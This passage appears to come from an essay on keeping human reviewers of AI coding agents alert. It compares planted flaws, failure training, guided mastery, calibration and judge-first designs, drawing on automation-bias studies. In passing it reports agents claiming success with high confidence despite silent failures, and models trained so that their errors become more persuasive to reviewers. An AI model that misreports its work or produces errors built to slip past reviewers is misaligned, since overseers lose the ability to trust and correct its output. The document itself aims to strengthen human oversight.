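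An agent's stated confidence may not warn her either. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents that designed mechanical parts in a single pass reported success on 98% of tasks, with an average confidence of 0.97. Across all the conditions in that study, the average was still 0.93 when the agent had silently failed. (It became more informative when the agents had to check their parts against measurements.)

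Confidence is more likely to reduce checking when errors are persuasive, because a convincing explanation or an agent that gives in to the reviewer can make the reviewer feel capable. Wen and colleagues provide experimental evidence that training a model can make its errors harder to catch, and their reviewers were often confident in the wrong answers they approved. But they did not measure whether reviewers became more confident in their own ability or checked less as a result.

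### Is this ordinary supervisory control?

Much of the older research still applies. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. One had examined the system's work at first but stopped "once I know it is doing a good job". Another checked less when rushing, and watched YouTube while the agent worked. A third said that when they were very busy, they might not notice they were accepting output this way. Experience of the system being reliable, time pressure and competing tasks would explain these lapses even if people's beliefs about their own ability had not changed.

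People can also stop looking even when failures are not very rare. In *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, about one response in four or five contained an error. That rate falls between the two constant failure rates in the first gauge experiment, and people monitored badly at both.

Someone could therefore argue that reviewing AI output is ordinary supervisory control, in which a person oversees an automated process and steps in when it goes wrong. Osano makes a similar point, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge observed that automating routine work leaves people to handle whatever the machine can't, but with less of the practice they need to do it. One of the 12 interviewees likewise said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". A defender of the supervisory-control view could add that pilots also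 miss silent faults, share credit with the autopilot and have to learn new versions of their software.

If that were the whole story, people should do well when errors are common and they have nothing else to do. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues created roughly those conditions. Half of the assertions that their programmers judged were wrong, and judging them was the only task, but the programmers still missed about half of the wrong ones. By contrast, Thackray and Touchstone's radar students caught most of the dangerous pairs that their computer aid missed, although such failures were rare. The radar task was tiring, but the students knew exactly what they were looking for. (The programmers were taking an online survey and may have tried less hard, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

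Plant operators also face faults that take expertise to diagnose, as a defender of this view could point out. Persuasive errors are harder for this view to explain. Wen and colleagues gave people the same kind of task and the same time limit before and after the model's training, and people approved more wrong answers afterwards. Competing work and long uneventful experience can't easily explain that increase, because the model had changed.

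Supervisory control therefore explains much of why reviewers stop looking, but much less of why they miss errors when they do look. If the developer stayed as alert on change 200 as she was on change 1, she would catch the errors she now skims past, but she would still approve the wrong refund rule if she didn't know the right one.

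## Feedback that keeps reviewers checking

Feedback could help keep the developer alert and teach her what to look for, but a lot depends on what it measures. Suppose a newer version of the agent leaves 10 flawed changes in a batch of 200, and two developers review the same batch.

| | Approves everything unread | Reads the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught (of 10) | 0 | 6 |
| Sound changes wrongly rejected (of 190) | 0 | 10 |
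| Correct decisions (of 200) | 190 (95%) | 186 (93%) |
| Hit rate | 0% | 60% |
| Counter at the end | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The developer who read nothing scores higher than the other reviewer on overall accuracy. She scores the same on items completed, and she finished in a few minutes.

She scores higher on overall accuracy because it counts a missed flaw and a needless objection equally. Suppose instead that a miss does m times as much harm as a needless objection. Approving everything then does 10m units of harm and reading the changes does 4m + 10, so reading is better when m is above about 1.7, ignoring the time it takes. A billing error that reaches customers surely does more than 1.7 times the harm of a needless objection.

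A second reviewer may not expose the problem. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) considers two graders who pass everything. They agree 100% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is undefined. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both are 1 here, which gives 0/0.

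The hit rate does expose it, but only if someone knows which changes are flawed. An employer could audit a sample of past decisions, but planting flaws is easier because real ones may be too rare for an audit to work well. In another of Jarmak's examples, 2% of items are defective, so a typical sample of 100 contains two defects, and a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

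### Planting known errors

Many airports already do this, because real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how the software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener judges the bag like any other, then learns that the threat was artificial. The system records the share of these threats that each screener finds. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

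A review tool could take a sound change, put a flaw in it and add it to the developer's queue under the agent's name. After she made her decision, the tool would show her the flaw and withdraw the change so that it couldn't reach the product. At the end of the month, she would see the share of planted flaws she found and the share of changes known to be sound that she objected to. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI companies, based on the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers.

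Planting errors may also help people find the real ones. As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. If the effect also applies to code review, developers could miss a larger share of an agent's errors as it improves and makes fewer of them.

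Becker and colleagues tested the remedy on students who searched for letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and got no feedback on those displays. One of the two blocks also included 50 extra displays that always contained a target. Students found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary displays in that block and 68.7% in the other. False alarms stayed below 2%, so the students had not simply become more willing to report a target.

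But the planted targets had to resemble the real ones. In another experiment, the extra displays showed some students only one of the two letters. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Becker and colleagues tracked students' eyes and found that planted targets hardly changed how many shapes students looked at before giving up (16.8 of 24, compared with 16.5). However, students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had been shown most often. If all the developer's planted flaws are unsafe database queries, she may get better at spotting those but still miss wrong refund rules.

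The students' improvement did not clearly depend on feedback. Half of the 81 students saw each planted target circled in red after they answered, and the other half got no feedback. Those with feedback found more of the ordinary targets, 75% against 68%. But this comparison includes the block in which nobody got feedback, and the gain from planted targets did not differ significantly between the two groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because without it, a planted target that someone misses can't change what that person expects.

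The students seem to have searched better because they expected to find something, not because they had more confidence in their own ability, as in Bandura's account, though nobody asked them how confident they were. The stopping model predicts a similar effect. With 10 flaws in 200 changes, a developer who believes that each check catches half of the remaining flaws runs two checks. If her employer adds 10 changes with planted flaws, 20 of 210 changes contain a flaw, and she runs three checks. If each check does catch half, her hit rate on the real flaws rises from 75% to 87.5%.

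The reviewer can also keep trusting the agent, because the tool shows her which flaws the tool itself planted. Trust normally gives her a reason to check less, but the tool may have planted a flaw in the next change, however good the agent is.

The students' gain came with extra displays and slightly slower searches. In the three experiments without eye tracking, they took 5% to 8% longer to decide that a display contained no target. The developer's third check would probably slow her down by more than that.

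Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed, according to Becker and colleagues. In one, researchers used an eye tracker to show people, during the search, which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. This kind of progress feedback shows how thoroughly people have looked, which is much closer to what a manager wants than a counter that reads "140 of 200 reviewed". But people did not search more thoroughly, and the low-prevalence effect was as large as before. Making people wait before they answered didn't remove the effect either.

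### Errors that look planted

At work, reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from their airport. The screeners judged that 34% either looked artificial, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags.

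Screeners at that airport found 88% of the projected threats. If they found all of the odd-looking 34%, they would have found 82% of the rest, so the odd images could have inflated the hit rate by about six points at most. That is tolerable for a monthly score. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise a more serious worry, that screeners might start looking for signs of a fake instead of for weapons.

Software companies could reduce this problem by reusing real flaws that a reviewer once missed. These flaws are realistic, and at least one person has found them hard to spot. But the collection would include only flaws that somebody eventually noticed, so it might still leave out the wrong refund rule.

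A precise score also requires many planted flaws. If the developer's true hit rate is H and she reviews n planted flaws, the standard error of her measured rate is √(H(1 − H)/n). With H at 60% and ten flaws, that is 15 points. Her employer would have to plant about 92 flaws to measure her hit rate to within ten points either way with 95% confidence. At ten minutes each, she would spend 15 hours reviewing code that nobody intends to use. Pooling the results of a whole team would take much less time per person, but the average wouldn't show which reviewers need help.

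Evidence from real airports is encouraging but limited. Becker and colleagues cite research showing that threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But the United States classifies performance data from the system, so it is hard to tell how often to project threats or which kinds work best.

### Letting the machine fail in training

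Training can also change what people expect. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for about half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

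In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had met such misses in training. The second group had also looked at the system's readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute rather than 14.

When the aid missed another fault a little later, the gap had almost gone. Of the students who had only had the warning, 22% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had had the training. The warned students had learned about as much from one failure as the others had from the training. In the simulation, though, a fault that nobody handles pushes the oxygen or pressure out of range, so people eventually see what they missed. A developer who approves a flawed change sees no such effect, so the training is more valuable to her.

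The training did not help with another kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper with the opposite result, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students who had seen these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they monitored the system no more closely when the aid was silent. In both experiments, students learned to distrust the function that had failed during training.

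*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used a similar simulation to test how long such a lesson lasts. The aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one.

| | No early failure | Early failure |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong diagnosis at the end | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |
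| Relevant readings checked, over 20 correct diagnoses | 92.0% | 97.4% |

The early failure also sharply reduced students' trust in the aid. Their trust recovered slowly but never reached the level of students who had not seen a failure. The extra checking lasted the whole two hours. But in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a single success seemed to undo the effect of a visible failure, though this finding is based on very few cases.

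The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to check a diagnosis, so the benefit seems to have taken little extra time. More checking would not have helped everyone, though, because five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had already opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that most of these five looked at the readings without properly taking them in.

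This is a reason to train the developer on each important kind of failure. She might need to see a test suite that passes when it shouldn't, a summary that leaves out a changed file, and a confident explanation of the wrong cause. Seeing only the first may not make her doubt the agent's explanations.

### Practice with less and less help

Failure training teaches people to expect errors, but it doesn't necessarily teach them how to find them. Bandura's guided mastery, the treatment in which phobic people handled snakes, was meant to build both skill and confidence. His 1977 paper lists aids a therapist might provide and later withdraw, including demonstrations, tasks of increasing difficulty, doing the task together and protection against what the person fears. Bandura argued that people find it harder to dismiss their success as a product of special circumstances when they have succeeded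 alone in more varied conditions.

A version for reviewers might begin with an instructor finding a race condition and explaining each step. The trainee and the instructor then look for one together. Next, the trainee uses a scanner that points her to the right line, then only to the right file, before the instructor turns it off. Finally, she reviews code from several agents, in more than one language, on her own. Some of the changes should be correct. Otherwise she will learn to expect a problem in every change, which would keep her alert but give her poor practice in deciding when to stop checking.

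All of this needs planted flaws, because otherwise nobody could tell the trainee whether she was right to approve a change.

Bandura's patients had too little confidence in themselves, while many reviewers seem to have too much confidence in their judgements. A treatment designed to raise confidence might make reviewers' overconfidence worse. But in the stopping model, confidence did harm only when it exceeded ability, and guided mastery should raise both.

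A trainee who catches one of the machine's mistakes has a mastery experience and a reason to trust the machine less. Missing one is an early failure, which Bandura thought especially damaging to self-efficacy, so it makes sense to start with mistakes she has a good chance of finding.

### Correcting confidence directly

Another approach is to show people how well their confidence matches their results. Each month, the developer could predict how many of ten planted flaws she will find. If she predicts nine and finds five, comparing the two numbers shows her that she was overconfident. This feedback would lower confidence in some reviewers and raise it in others, so average self-efficacy might not change.

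*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports three studies of this idea in AI-assisted decisions. In the first, people whose self-confidence better matched their accuracy also tended to rely on the AI more appropriately. The second compared three ways of correcting people's confidence. The third tested correction while people made decisions with the AI and found both advantages and limitations.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean catching more of the machine's mistakes. In *As Confidence Aligns*, when the AI acted as an adviser, people with poorly calibrated confidence were more likely to reject its correct advice (a correlation of 0.34). But they were also less likely to accept its wrong advice (−0.23). Their final decisions were slightly less accurate overall (−0.22). If calibration caused these differences, correcting it would have made people more accurate but also readier to accept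 a wrong answer. A reviewer whose main job is to stop wrong answers might not want that trade. (When the AI acted as an equal partner, poor calibration went with worse reliance in both directions.)

### Judging before seeing the answer

Designers can also make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's, which is one form of "cognitive forcing", a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that such steps can reduce overreliance on an AI. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But it also cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The steps worked especially badly for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may well be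 the people a manager most wants to slow down.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, found no advantage in making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Clinicians who did so scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. Clinicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. When the AI is better than the person, someone who has already committed to an answer may keep a worse one. But the scores combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show which order was better for catching its mistakes.

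A small experiment on visual puzzles suggests how this could happen. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people answer each puzzle alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation. The researchers told participants the AI was right about 76% of the time.

| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
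|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People would probably have done much better by copying the AI every time. Their odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in their first answer. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

That experiment had no comparison group that skipped the first judgement, but in a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 people saw the AI's answer straight away. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles and people scored between 54% and 61%, so they ended up much closer to its accuracy. The puzzles may also have been harder, since a separate group working alone solved only 25%, and that would give people more reason to defer. Deferring hurt their results when the AI was wrong. They solved only 16% to 38% of those puzzles,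 depending on what else they saw.

Judging first therefore seems most useful when the reviewer knows something that the machine doesn't. It also takes a lot of work for code, because a developer who wrote every change herself before looking at the agent's version would have no use for the agent. Before opening the agent's version, she could instead list the cases that the code must handle. For a billing change, she might write "a charge, then an equal refund, should leave zero", and then run that case. The list takes a few minutes to write, and the agent's explanation can't influence it once it's written, but it can include only the cases she knows about.

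### How the designs compare

The table compares the designs by what they do to the two beliefs and to the hit rate. "Should" marks a prediction.

| Design | Self-efficacy | Trust in the system | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors at work | Should move towards real ability | Need not change | Up by about six points in letter searches, with no gain for a letter that never appeared among the planted ones |
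| Machine failures in training | Not measured | Fell sharply, then partly recovered | Up for the kind of failure people had met |
| Guided mastery | Rose in people with phobias | Should not change directly | Should rise with skill |
| Calibrating confidence | Should fall in overconfident reviewers and rise in doubtful ones | Should not change directly | Unclear |
| Judging first | Unclear | Unclear | Mixed results |

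The evidence that people catch more errors is strongest for planted errors and machine failures. Both seem to work by making people expect errors, and neither had to make people more confident. Guided mastery is the most promising of the five for the wrong refund rule, because it is the only one meant to teach people what they don't yet know.

An employer could start with guided practice on many kinds of flaw, including some in output that the agent presents with complete confidence, and then plant a few flaws a month in the ordinary queue. The developer might then see "You found 7 of 10 planted flaws and expected to find 9. You objected to 8 of 150 sound changes."
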